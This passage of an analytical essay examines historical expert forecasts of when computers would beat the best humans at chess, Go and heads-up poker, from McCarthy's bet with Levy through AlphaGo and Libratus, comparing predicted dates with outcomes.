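In August 1968, less than a year after Simon's deadline passed, McCarthy made a more modest forecast. He had just lost a friendly game to David Levy, the 23-year-old Scottish champion, at a party in Edinburgh during an AI conference. He said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, recount that Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and that the host, Donald Michie, took half of the bet.

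In Newborn's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy says he thought the world's leading expert in AI was being unrealistic. A few weeks earlier, he had easily beaten a program that McCarthy's group had worked on. When Papert heard about the bet, he wanted to give computers only five years, but Levy told him that would be unfair and let him join on a ten-year limit. Another programmer joined and Michie doubled his share, bringing the stakes to £1,250 at a time when Levy was earning £895 a year.

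In 1978, at the end of the bet's ten years, Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, in Toronto. He won the match 3½–1½ by making slow moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to calculate. But he nearly lost the first game before drawing it, and he lost the fourth after he got overconfident and played a sharp opening to see what would happen. No one had written down the terms of the bet, and McCarthy would have won it if the program had needed to win only one game.

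McCarthy paid up cheerfully. He told Levy that he had expected an intelligent program to win, but that all the real progress had come from *brute-force* programs, which search enormous numbers of positions with little understanding of any of them. He therefore didn't think his own idea had been tested.

Levy then bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him for another five years, and won that bet too. He made no more of these bets after 1984 because he expected to lose. He left a standing prize, including $1,000 of his own money, for the first program to beat him. Deep Thought won it in December 1989 by four games to none, as Levy had predicted. McCarthy had expected a program to beat Levy within ten years, but it took 21, even though Levy was far weaker than the world champion.

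This account also corrects Keenable's timeline of missed predictions, in which Levy loses later extensions of his bet. Levy says he won the only extension that had a deadline. His bets were therefore good forecasts and shouldn't count as predictions that progress would come later than it did.

### Forecasts from the 1980s

Ken Thompson, who built the chess computer Belle, recalled in 2012 that someone had polled the participants at a world computer chess championship around 1980 on whether and when a computer would beat the world champion. He remembered answering 2011 and everyone else being far too optimistic.

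A record from the time is consistent with this memory, which is useful because such memories deserve some suspicion, especially when the person remembering comes out as the only sensible one. In *John McCarthy and computer chess*, posted to an online discussion group on November 25, 1981, mclure (1981) wrote that Thompson expected a computer world champion in 25 to 30 years, or between 2006 and 2011. mclure's own guess was 25 to 40 years. Thompson apparently thought that brute force had "hit a brick wall", with the best programs only just at master level.

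The record supports Thompson's memory of what he said, but not the moral of his story. Deep Blue won in 1997, so his forecast of 2011 was 14 years too late. Anyone at the championship who named a year from 1984 to 2010 came closer. Without the other answers, it's impossible to say how many did, but Thompson, the lone pessimist, was the most accurate person there only if his colleagues expected a computer champion almost at once.

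Expert opinion stayed divided for the rest of the decade. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 computing conference couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human player. That year, a columnist in Creative Computing (1984) predicted that a program would win a tournament game against a grandmaster by 1994, and a program did so four years later. In January 1988, a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way", according to Scientific American (1990). Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen.

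In the excitement after that win, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who led a computer chess team at Carnegie Mellon, predicted that a machine would be stronger than Kasparov within a few years. Rocks (1989) reported the figure as three years in *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a February column in a New Zealand newspaper. The following month, Keene (1989) reported it as four years in *Computer slayer*. Rocks also wrote that Berliner was in charge of Deep Thought, when he actually ran its rival, HiTech, so perhaps neither number is very reliable. The prediction was four or five years too early, depending on which figure is used.

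Rocks summed up the history quite well in a chess column. He wrote that programmers' predictions had been "wildly optimistic", but that every chess writer who had said "never" was eventually proved wrong.

In 1989, Kasparov still believed that a computer would never be world champion. When a French magazine asked him that year whether one would, he answered "Ridiculous!", in the translation given in *Chess and Computers*. That October, he beat Deep Thought in both games of a short match. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported his win and a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, who expected a computer world champion within four years. Adams's forecast was three years too early, and Kasparov was wrong that it would never happen.

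The best forecast of the period came from McCarthy. In the 1989 draft he thought it plausible that known techniques and expected advances in hardware would let a program defeat the world champion "under normal match conditions" within ten years. He added that the program would probably use special chess hardware. Deep Blue beat the champion eight years later, using custom chips. In 1968 McCarthy had also given computers ten years to beat a much weaker player, and had been wrong. By 1989 he had better evidence, because machines were already beating grandmasters, and he no longer had to assume that anyone would invent something new.

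### The Edmonton survey of 1989

The most useful chess forecast is a survey, because it gathered all the answers in one place. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada, 43 computer scientists and strong players each named the year when they expected a program to be able to beat the human champion, or said "never". Levy and Monty Newborn printed the responses in *How Computers Play Chess* (1991).

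The figures in circulation come from a reader's summary of the book. In March 1993 Jay Whitley posted them to a chess discussion group, in a thread that survives as Phelps and Whitley (1993), *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*. Whitley judged that the median was about 2000. The mean was 2005, leaving out anyone who said "never". He listed five of the 43 answers:

- Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought and later Deep Blue: 1994
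- Larry Kaufman, a chess master who worked on programs: 1995
- Robert Hyatt, co-author of the former world champion program Cray Blitz: 2000
- David Levy: 2014
- David Cahlander: never

The median answer was three years too late, and the mean was eight years too late. A few very late dates pull up the mean, which would be later still if it could include "never". If Cahlander was the only one to answer "never", treating his answer as 2100 would add about two years to the mean. The median is the better summary because it can include "never" without assigning it a date.

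A three-year miss is small, and its size depends on how the survey question is interpreted. Levy said in 2005 that Deep Blue was close to Kasparov's strength when it beat him, but not yet equal to it. Levy (1997) had rated it among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Whitley understood the question to be when a computer would be clearly *superior*. That would move the date later, perhaps to 2006, when Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. The median forecast would then be six years too early, and the mean almost exactly right.

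People's answers in the 1993 thread depended heavily on such details. One poster expected a computer to win a single game against the champion in 1996 and a match in 2020. A computer did win its first game in February 1996, but it won its first match only fifteen months later. Another poster guessed 1993 for a game and 2003 for a match. A third thought there would never be a match, because no champion would agree to one after losing a game. Two people gave dates that were too early, 1994 and 1996, although the one who chose 1996 didn't specify a game or a match. Counting him, seven posters gave a date for a match or said never, and five of them were too late, even though the match was only four years away. They had chosen to reply to a post, so they were hardly a sample of experts.

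Hyatt, an expert by any standard, was among the five. Whitley asked in his post whether Hyatt wanted to change his answer of 2000, and Hyatt changed it to "2010-2020". He explained that his program couldn't judge whether an isolated passed pawn (one with no enemy pawns able to stop it and no friendly pawns beside it to defend it) would win the game or be lost. Hyatt could usually tell, but the program couldn't search far enough ahead to find out, and two weeks earlier it had struggled to defend one. He doubted that Deep Blue would reach the search depth its designers hoped for. Even if it did, he expected Kasparov to survive the tactics and win through his understanding of the game.

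Two days later, in the same thread, Hyatt put Kasparov "no more than 200-300 rating points" above the best programs. By the Elo formula, a program that far behind would score between 15% and 24% against him. Programs had been closing that gap for years. Hyatt had spent a long time on a problem he couldn't solve, and because of it he added ten to twenty years to his forecast. The people at IBM needed only enough speed and chess knowledge to beat one man over six games, not a general solution.

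Forecasters could just as easily be too optimistic if they trusted speed too much. A poster in the thread cited studies in which searching one extra *ply*, a single move by one side, was worth about 200 rating points. From Deep Thought to Deep Blue, the number of positions examined per second rose nearly 300-fold. With five replies to consider at each move, that increase allows about 3½ extra plies, worth 700 points. Deep Thought played at about 2500, so by this rule Deep Blue should have reached 3200. Its actual strength was probably some 400 points lower. Someone who applied the rule in 1989 to the machines then being designed could easily have expected a champion by the early 1990s.

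| Made in | Forecaster | Program beats the champion | Compared with May 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | By 1967 | About 30 years too early |
| 1981 | Ken Thompson | 2006–2011 | 9–14 years too late |
| 1986 | Adriaan de Groot | Never | Too late |
| 1989 | Hans Berliner | By 1992 or 1993 | 4–5 years too early |
| 1989 | John McCarthy | By 1999 | Right |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey, median | About 2000 | 3 years too late |
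| 1989 | Garry Kasparov | Never | Too late |
| 1990 | Jim Adams | By 1994 | 3 years too early |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years too late |

Simon's forecast is by far the oldest and least accurate of the dated forecasts. Among forecasts made once grandmaster-level machines existed, some predicted dates that were too early and others predicted dates that were too late, with larger errors in the forecasts that were too late. Quoting only Simon is accurate about the 1950s but misleading about the years when people knew most about computer chess.

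### Which of Levy's forecasts counts?

A single forecaster's record can be told just as selectively as a field's. In 2016 Levy looked back on his own in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* and judged that most of his public predictions had been "spot on". He listed his two winning bets and an article in which he had "predicted 1997" as the first year when a program would win a match against a reigning world champion. (He also admitted to having been badly wrong about Go.)

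*When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986) appeared in the journal of the International Computer Chess Association. Levy described his method, a standard trend extrapolation, to Newborn in 2005. He had plotted how well programs performed against humans in major events by year, then drawn the best-fitting straight line. He told Newborn that the line reached the world champion's level in 1997.

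Whitley, working from Levy and Newborn's book in 1993, reported a different year. By his account, Levy's graph used ratings from 1967 to 1985 and projected 1994. The discrepancy may be innocent. The line may have crossed "world champion level" in one year and the level needed to win a match in another, the book may have redrawn the graph, or Whitley may have misread it. Levy may also have misremembered the projected date as the one that proved correct. Neither man quotes the 1986 article, which is the only thing that can settle the matter, so the claim that the forecast was exactly right remains unproved. Even 1994 would have been a good forecast, since it was made eight years ahead and missed by three.

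Levy's stated beliefs are harder to reconcile with a prediction of 1997. In the Edmonton survey, three years after drawing the line, he answered 2014. In 1997, he didn't think IBM could have improved Deep Blue enough in the fifteen months since Kasparov had beaten it.

Levy's 2016 article also leaves out an earlier forecast. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, which reprints part of a 1979 interview, quotes him as writing six years earlier that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century. He thought then that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, but by 1979 he was "absolutely sure" that there would be one.

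| Made in | Levy's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | No program will beat him within ten years | Right |
| About 1973 | No program will be an International Master before 2000 | Deep Thought beat Levy, an International Master, 4–0 in 1989 |
| 1979 | No program will beat him for another five years | Right |
| 1986 | Trend line reaches the world champion in 1997 (Levy) or 1994 (Whitley) | Exactly right, or three years too early |
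| 1989 | A program will be able to beat the champion in 2014 | 17 years too late |
| 1989 | Deep Thought will beat him 4–0 | Right |
| 1997 | Deep Blue has not improved enough to beat Kasparov | Wrong |

Levy's admirers can accurately quote his bets and the trend line, and his critics the science-fiction remark and the 2014 date. He was excellent at judging how he would do against the programs of the next few years, but much too cautious about when a program would win the world title whenever he relied on his own judgement instead of the graph. He explained his doubts to Newborn in 1997, saying he had been "conditioned" over many years by "people predicting progress faster than it came".

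## Did experts expect Go to take much longer than it did?

David Levy was even more cautious about Go than about chess. In his 2016 HuffPost UK article, he wrote that he had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a Go professional by 1994. Since then, he had been telling "anyone who would listen" that programs would need until "2035 or thereabouts" to reach world-champion level. By the time of the article, AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui and was about to play Lee Sedol. Levy admitted, "Well, I was wrong"; his estimate was 19 years too late.

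Levy chose his date because Go has many more possible moves than chess and because strong Go players often can't explain why one move is better than another. They say that a player's stones have "better shape", which doesn't help a programmer much, and Levy couldn't see how programs would improve quickly if experts couldn't pass on what they knew. AlphaGo didn't need those explanations because it learned from millions of positions in recorded games. Levy himself put his error down to not expecting Hassabis to take up Go.

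Few people knew more than Levy about programs that play games, so this is a real case of an expert predicting a date that was far too late. The only evidence for the forecast is his own recollection, but people rarely invent forecasts that make them look bad.

### The hundred-year remark

The most extreme Go forecast in circulation dates from July 29, 1997, eleven weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* quotes Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and "maybe even longer". The article gives no indication that he had ever worked on a Go program.

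Hut's name tends to be left out when people repeat the remark. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* reproduces a 2014 passage that presents it as the newspaper's own view. That makes a scientist's comment about his hobby sound like a considered judgement. Hut's stated reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of study. That may well have been true in 1997, but it was not evidence of how fast the programs would improve.

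The Go programmers in the article gave no dates. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs, said that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go". The article supports this with a calculation that looking 14 moves ahead in Go would leave about ten thousand trillion possibilities, even after discarding the unpromising ones. A machine that checked 200 million a second, as Deep Blue did, would need a year and a half for one move and would still have no reliable way to tell which position was best.

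This was a good argument that Deep Blue's method wouldn't work for Go, but it wasn't evidence of how long it would take to find a method that did. A Taiwanese foundation's offer of $1.4 million for a program that beat a human champion was due to expire in 2000, and the article included a joke that programmers hoped for an extension of "another century or two".

Computer Go enthusiasts were more hopeful. Also in 1997, Darren Cook asked them when a program would reach 1 dan, the first of the strong amateur ranks, and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about 1-dan level, found the answers optimistic. According to computer-go.info, he wondered whether people would say the same with $1,000 at stake, and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011.

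Cook took the bet. Ball (2012), in *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, reports that Tromp beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0 at the end of 2010. In January 2012 he played a newer program, Zen, and lost 3–1. Tromp's bet was thus an excellent forecast. Accounts of how experts underestimated AI rarely mention the people it went against, who expected *faster* progress at Go.

### Always about ten years away

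Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programmers began to use in Go around 2006, changed the outlook. It avoids the problem of judging a position. To evaluate a move, the program plays out the rest of the game thousands of times, choosing random legal moves for both sides, and records who wins each time. If one move leads to a win in 73% of these games and another in 54%, the first is probably better, and the program spends more time exploring what follows from it.

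The example comes from *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, a 2014 IEEE Spectrum article by three researchers who had built a Go program at the University of Alberta. One of them, Jonathan Schaeffer, a specialist in game-playing programs, thought by then that a computer might soon beat the best players. "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime," he said. He had held that earlier view around 2004, before the new method, and changed his mind when the programs improved.

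In early 2009, Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, asked a computer-Go mailing list when a program would beat a professional, because he wanted some numbers for a talk. The previous August a program called MoGo, running on a supercomputer, had beaten the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. (A weaker Go player may start with extra stones on the board, and each is worth about one amateur rank.) Hearn had worked out how long it would take to close the gap with faster computers alone:

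1. When MoGo's programmers doubled its computing power, it won 63% of games against the old version, an improvement of about half a stone.
2. A whole stone therefore takes four times the computing power.
3. If computing power doubles every two years, programs gain a stone every four years.
4. Kim thought that the game would be hard with eight stones, so MoGo had about eight to make up. That would take 32 years.

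Hearn's calculation gave a date of 2040. He found this surprisingly long, since ten years seemed "intuitively reasonable" to him. He noted that the calculation assumed no improvement in the Monte Carlo method, but guessed that better methods would shorten the wait by only "maybe a decade". The calculated date turned out to be 24 years too late, while his intuitive estimate was about three years too late.

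Other people also kept predicting ten years. In June 2011, someone in a Go forum thread called *Computers reach 5d on KGS* thought that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" off. The following March, Althofer, in *Provocative Question*, asked members of the same forum when professionals would start needing a handicap against programs. One said at least five years. Another thought it would take about ten years for a program to beat a professional in an even game.

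Rémi Coulom gave *Wired* a forecast of "maybe ten years" in 2014. His forecast best supports DeepMind's claim because he worked in the field and had written Crazy Stone, the first program to use Monte Carlo methods successfully in Go. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that programs might beat the world champion in "about a decade" if they kept gaining about one rank a year.

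The date implied by "ten years" slipped from 2019 to 2024 in five years, while the handicap that programs needed against professionals fell from nine stones to four. People don't seem to have calculated the ten-year figure, and seem instead to have used it to mean that something was not imminent but would probably happen. The forum member in 2011 even offered it as a sign of fast progress ("not that far off"), though people now quote it as an example of pessimism.

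DeepMind's version also overstates Coulom's estimate. Ten years from 2014 is 2024, only about eight years after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win. DeepMind's version also changes "maybe ten years", a rough guess that could be wrong either way, into a minimum of "at least a decade".

### The show of hands in 2012

An unusual Go forecast came from the audience at a two-day celebration of Alan Turing's centenary that the Association for Computing Machinery held in San Francisco in June 2012. Someone asked panelist Ken Thompson, a Turing Award winner, when computers would beat people at Go.

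Thompson replied with his story about being the lone pessimist in the chess poll of around 1980. He was pessimistic about Go as well. The moderator then asked the audience to raise their hands as he called out numbers of years, starting at around 90 and coming down in tens. Some people raised their hands at each number, including quite a few at ten. Then he asked who thought it would take less than ten years.

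One man raised his hand, and people laughed. When the moderator asked who he was and why he thought so, he said he was putting together things like the analysis of facial expressions, and that Go wasn't "purely" a logical problem but also a human one. The moderator replied that he spoke like a true poker player.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three years and nine months later. It's hard to know how much credit the man deserves. If he meant that a program would read its opponent's face, he was right by luck, because that doesn't help a program play Go. But he may have been thinking of the pattern recognition that programs need to analyse faces. In that case he had a better reason than anyone else in the room, since AlphaGo used the same kind of neural network that had recently become good at recognising patterns in images.

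In one retelling, "0 of 33 Turing Award winners" expected the win in time. The number 33 comes from the event's publicity, *ACM Webcasting Turing Centenary Celebration Today, Saturday* (Gianchandani, 2012), which announced that 33 winners would be there. *In Honor of Alan Turing*, in Communications of the ACM, later counted 32. More importantly, other people in the audience voted too. ACM (2012) put the audience at over 1,000, so the winners made up about 3% of it at most. Nobody recorded whether or how any of the winners voted, and many people in the audience never raised a hand.

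The question was also ambiguous, because "ten years" could mean *within* ten years or *about* ten years, and people evidently took it in different ways. Some people raised their hands for the first time at 50. If everyone had understood the question as "within", those people would already have raised them at 60, because a win within 50 years is also a win within 60. On either reading, someone who expected Go to take eight years could reasonably have voted at ten and then kept their hand down for "less than ten" because they had already answered.

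Those who voted for ten years were off by about six years, a tolerable error on a question about a game most of them had never studied. People choosing at random among the moderator's numbers would have been off by about 40 years on average.

The way the moderator ran the poll probably pushed the answers later. People's estimates tend to drift towards whatever number they hear first, an effect that psychologists call anchoring, and the first number here was around 90. The countdown also worked like an auction in which the price starts high and falls, so that anyone unsure could settle on an early, high number. (The laughter can't have influenced the vote much, because it came at the last option.)

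Thompson's warning against optimism may also have encouraged the audience to forecast too late. He was a famous computer scientist and had just told them that he alone had resisted the optimism about chess, so they had good reason to want to sound like him. His story was a poor warning, since his own chess forecast had been 14 years too late. Nobody put the question to a similar audience without the story, so there's no way to measure its effect. But this is the clearest case in the history of game forecasts of someone citing an old mistake just before other people made the opposite one.

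### What the trend implied

The prizewinners could have consulted a decent record of progress. On KGS, a server where people and programs play Go online, Zen was ranked 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to Ball. It gained four ranks in three years, or about 1.3 a year. Handicap games show almost the same rate. MoGo needed nine stones against Kim in August 2008. In March 2012, Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the top rank, 9 dan, with five stones and then with four. The handicap therefore fell by five stones in a little over three and a half years, or about 1.4 a year.

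One reader of the Turing centenary story later calculated that a forecaster in 2012 could have expected programs to match the world's best player in about 2017. Programs had been improving by about a stone a year for decades, and the best player was slightly less than five stones stronger than a KGS 5-dan, so the gap would take about five years to close. The reader allowed for an error of one or two stones, or one or two years at that rate.

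The extrapolation can also start from the Takemiya games of March 2012, when Zen was four stones short. At a stone a year, Zen would have drawn level in March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. At the faster recent rate of 1.4 stones a year, it would have drawn level in early 2015.

Bostrom also used a rate of about one rank a year, but estimated that it would take a decade. At that rate, programs would gain ten stones in a decade, more than twice the handicap Zen had received when it beat a top professional. Perhaps he treated the nine professional ranks as worth a full stone each. They are much closer together than amateur ranks, so this would have made the gap between programs and the best players look far larger than it was.

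The five-year answer looks better than it should, however, because the trend did not continue. In a forum poll in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), held that spring, 22 of the 27 voters expected a program to hold a steady 7-dan rank within two years. One of them said that even two years "would be a major slowdown", and that he and others had once expected programs to stall in the dan ranks, "but it just hasn't happened".

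According to *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016), Zen did not reach 7 dan until January 2016, and then only briefly. The forum's voters had been too early by about two years or more. Their previous poll was much more accurate. In June 2011, half of the 30 voters in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* said a steady 6-dan program was six to twelve months away, and a program reached that rank about nine months later.

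Handicap games also showed the slowdown. Crazy Stone beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap, but that was no better than Zen's result in 2012. The University of Alberta notes that, before AlphaGo, top professionals could still beat the best programs when giving them three stones. At the end of 2015, a forecaster who assumed that programs were at least three stones short and gaining half a stone a year would have predicted a wait of at least six years, until 2021 or later. Coulom's "maybe ten years" was therefore defensible in 2014, when programs had barely improved in two years.

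Some Go players in 2012 had expected this. In the discussion that Althofer started, one argued that programs would need "a new approach" to play like a solid professional, because Monte Carlo programs didn't really understand the game. Althofer recalled that programmers had warned him a year or two earlier that the method would soon reach its limit. He had believed them, but after Zen's wins he was unsure. The programmers were roughly right about the method, but they couldn't know how soon the next one would arrive.

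### Brundage's critique

Brundage published his post on February 27, 2016, between the announcement of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui and the match with Lee Sedol. He argued that the claim about experts expecting another decade was based on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". He knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts thought about the future of computer Go, and he could name several people who had expected faster progress:

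- In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake humans in four years.
- At a conference in early 2015, Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling gave it "a maximum of five years".
- Alex Champandard reported that a gathering of game AI experts, about a year before the post, had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress.

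Brundage had made his own forecast on January 6, 2015, when he wrote on Twitter that DeepMind would probably "make some big progress on Go" in the next two years. He based this on a paper from a few weeks earlier, some of whose authors worked at DeepMind. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the paper's neural network beat GNU Go, a standard program, in 97% of games and played as well as a leading Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move. Anyone who followed the research could therefore see that a new approach was working a year before AlphaGo was announced.

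These examples show that experts disagreed. But Brundage picked them after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so they have the same weakness as the examples he was criticising. Bowling made his forecast in conversation, and Brundage made it public a year later. The forecast was also an upper limit, like Simon's "within ten years", so it could be wrong only if Go took longer than he predicted. Yamashita made a riskier forecast by naming a date, and he was right to within a year.

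Brundage accepted that AlphaGo had surprised some real experts, and wrote that people like Coulom were "hardly ignorant" of the subject. He also acknowledged that the trend had slowed, so Yamashita would probably have given a later date if he had repeated his calculation in 2015. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

His more general advice was to trust models over gut feelings, but Go supports this less well than he suggests. Yamashita's model did very well, but Hearn's calculation was off by 24 years and his gut feeling by three. Yamashita extrapolated from the programs' results, which already reflected better methods as well as faster machines, while Hearn extrapolated only from the speed of the machines.

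| Made in | Forecaster | Programs beat the best players | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | In 100 years, maybe longer | At least 81 years too late |
| After 1994 | David Levy | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
| 2008 | Hearn, by calculation | About 2040 | 24 years too late |
| 2009 | Hearn, by intuition | About 2019 | 3 years too late |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | 2015 | 1 year too early |
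| 2011 | Go forum member | About 2021 | 5 years too late |
| 2012 | Show of hands in San Francisco | Mostly 2022 or later | Mostly 6 years or more too late |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | By 2020 | Right |

Using a stricter date for the milestone makes little difference. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* gives May 2017, the date of the Ke Jie match, as its preferred date. One match doesn't prove that AlphaGo was stronger than Ke Jie, but a version from that October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games, so AlphaGo was almost certainly stronger by then. With 2017 as the milestone, Coulom's forecast was seven years too late instead of eight, and Yamashita's was two years too early instead of one.

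Most forecasts in the table were too late, as the popular story about Go suggests, but not all of them came from experts. Hut, Bostrom and most of the San Francisco audience had no special knowledge of computer Go. Among those who did work on game programs, Levy and Coulom were much too late, while Yamashita and Bowling were about right. Some leading experts did expect to wait about ten more years, but nobody has produced a survey from the years just before AlphaGo showing that most experts did.

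### What DeepMind added

Forecasters were extending a trend that came mostly from very small teams. One programmer reportedly wrote Zen, and Facebook had one or two people working on its program, darkforest. Brundage estimated that DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who already knew a great deal about computer Go.

DeepMind also used far more hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo it tested ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which are well suited to running neural networks. Brundage couldn't find another Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and Crazy Stone used no GPUs.

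DeepMind measured the effect of hardware by running AlphaGo on different numbers of processors. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, its Elo rating was around 2200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. On the largest set of machines, it was well over 3000. By the Elo formula, an 800-point lead means winning about 99% of games. Silver and colleagues treat 230 points as roughly one amateur rank, so the extra hardware added at least three ranks. That is three years of progress at a rank a year, or six or more at the slower pace of 2012 to 2015.

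Hardware also mattered in the match against Fan Hui. Only the version of AlphaGo that ran across many machines was rated above the range estimated for him, and only slightly. Brundage thought Fan Hui might have won some or even all of the games against the single-machine version.

But hardware was only part of the explanation. Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs and reached only 5 dan on KGS, while AlphaGo, running on one machine with eight GPUs, was already much stronger than any of its rivals. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaGo beat these rivals with its random playouts switched off, using a neural network to estimate who was ahead, a task that Levy and the programmers of 1997 had thought very hard.

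Brundage used the hardware tests to make his own forecast. DeepMind had run them at two seconds per move, so he extrapolated to the roughly five minutes AlphaGo would have against Lee Sedol. This gave a rating of around 3500, about Lee's level, without counting any improvements to the program since October. He concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of beating Lee.

Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the record of hobbyists and small research groups, because that record included no effort on DeepMind's scale. Champandard's colleagues came closest, by saying what might happen if a company like Google tried. Levy's excuse about Hassabis is a version of the same point, and it is better than it sounds, because to predict the date he had to predict whether somebody rich would take an interest.

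Zen, another Go program, offers some evidence of how long Go would have taken without DeepMind. A forum member called Uberdude reported in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* that Zen had beaten a 6-dan professional in June 2016 after receiving a two-stone handicap, a first for a program on sale to the public. Uberdude compared DeepMind's success to a helicopter lift to the summit while the other programs were still climbing. If Zen had improved by one stone a year, it would have caught up with that professional in 2018, or in 2020 at half a stone a year. The very best players would have held out a little longer. On this estimate, DeepMind brought the milestone forward by roughly two to five years. The true figure may be higher, because Zen's developers could already read DeepMind's paper by then.

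## What do the poker forecasts show?

Ten months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a program called Libratus beat four of the world's best players of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Noam Brown, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built it with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm. "Nobody expected this, not even us," Brown wrote in an email quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*. He noted that their previous program had lost to professionals 20 months earlier, and that betting sites had made Libratus a 4-to-1 underdog.

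Forecasts that computers would take a long time to win at poker are hard to find. Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker. Next Up* makes the poker win sound similar to the Go win by putting the two side by side and repeating the claim that AlphaGo won ten years before many researchers expected. It gives no such figure for poker.

In Texas hold'em, each player has two hidden cards and shares five face-up cards with everyone else. Players bet as the shared cards appear. In *limit* poker, the rules fix the size of each bet, while in *no-limit* a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips.

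### From Claudico to Libratus

The previous program, Claudico, played four professionals at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. According to Ganzfried, one of its programmers, the two players in each pair of professionals played the same hands with the cards reversed, so that one player's good luck was the partner's bad luck (*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, 2015). After 80,000 hands, the professionals were $732,713 ahead in play money. The big blind, a compulsory bet that poker players use as a unit, was $100, so they had won about 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

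The university and the casino announced a "statistical tie" (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). This was defensible, because luck varies so much from hand to hand that the professionals' lead fell just short of statistical significance. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, made a fair point when he told the Los Angeles Times (*Great Read*, 2015) that he doubted the scientists would have called it a tie if they had been ahead. By 2017, Brown was saying that Claudico had lost "by a fairly wide margin", which made the recovery more impressive.

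Libratus played 120,000 hands in January 2017 and finished $1,766,250 ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is a win rate of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown put the statistical significance at 99.98%.

Libratus fixed two of Claudico's main weaknesses. Claudico had prepared replies to only certain bet sizes and rounded any other bet to one of those, so the professionals exploited this by betting amounts in between. It also gave too little weight to *blockers*, cards that a player can't have because the opponent holds them. If Claudico bet as though it had the best possible flush, an opponent holding the ace needed for that flush knew it was bluffing. Libratus recalculated its strategy after every bet in the last two rounds of a hand, and overnight it worked out replies to the bet sizes that the professionals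 had used most in the early rounds.

Brown gave a different impression of the team's expectations in his interview with Pempus, *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*. He said that before the match "we thought we had a small edge over the humans". Libratus was beating Claudico by 10 to 12 big blinds per 100 hands, slightly more than the professionals' margin against Claudico.

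The comparison turned out to be misleading. The professionals had won much of their money by finding and exploiting Claudico's weaknesses, while Libratus had beaten it without looking for any. So Libratus was much better than the professionals, and its makers were surprised by the size of its win, though not by the win itself.

### What did the betting odds mean?

On the day the match began, Sandholm said that betting sites were offering odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against Libratus (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*). At 4-to-1, a $1 bet on Libratus wins $4, so it breaks even on average if Libratus wins one time in five, an implied chance of 20%. At 5-to-1, the implied chance is about 17%. Bookmakers build in a profit margin by offering slightly worse odds on both sides, so they probably thought Libratus's chance was a little lower.

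Libratus's single win is only weak evidence that the bettors were too pessimistic. Suppose someone thought beforehand that Libratus's true chance of winning was equally likely to be 20% or 50%. After the win, they should put the probability that the true chance was 50% at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%.

The odds also may not reflect expert opinion. The reports don't include the betting sites' names or the amounts staked. Bettors could have known that Claudico had lost, but they presumably hadn't seen the team's private tests.

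Even if the odds were wrong, they don't imply that anyone expected a long wait. The match results allow a rough conversion from odds to a date:

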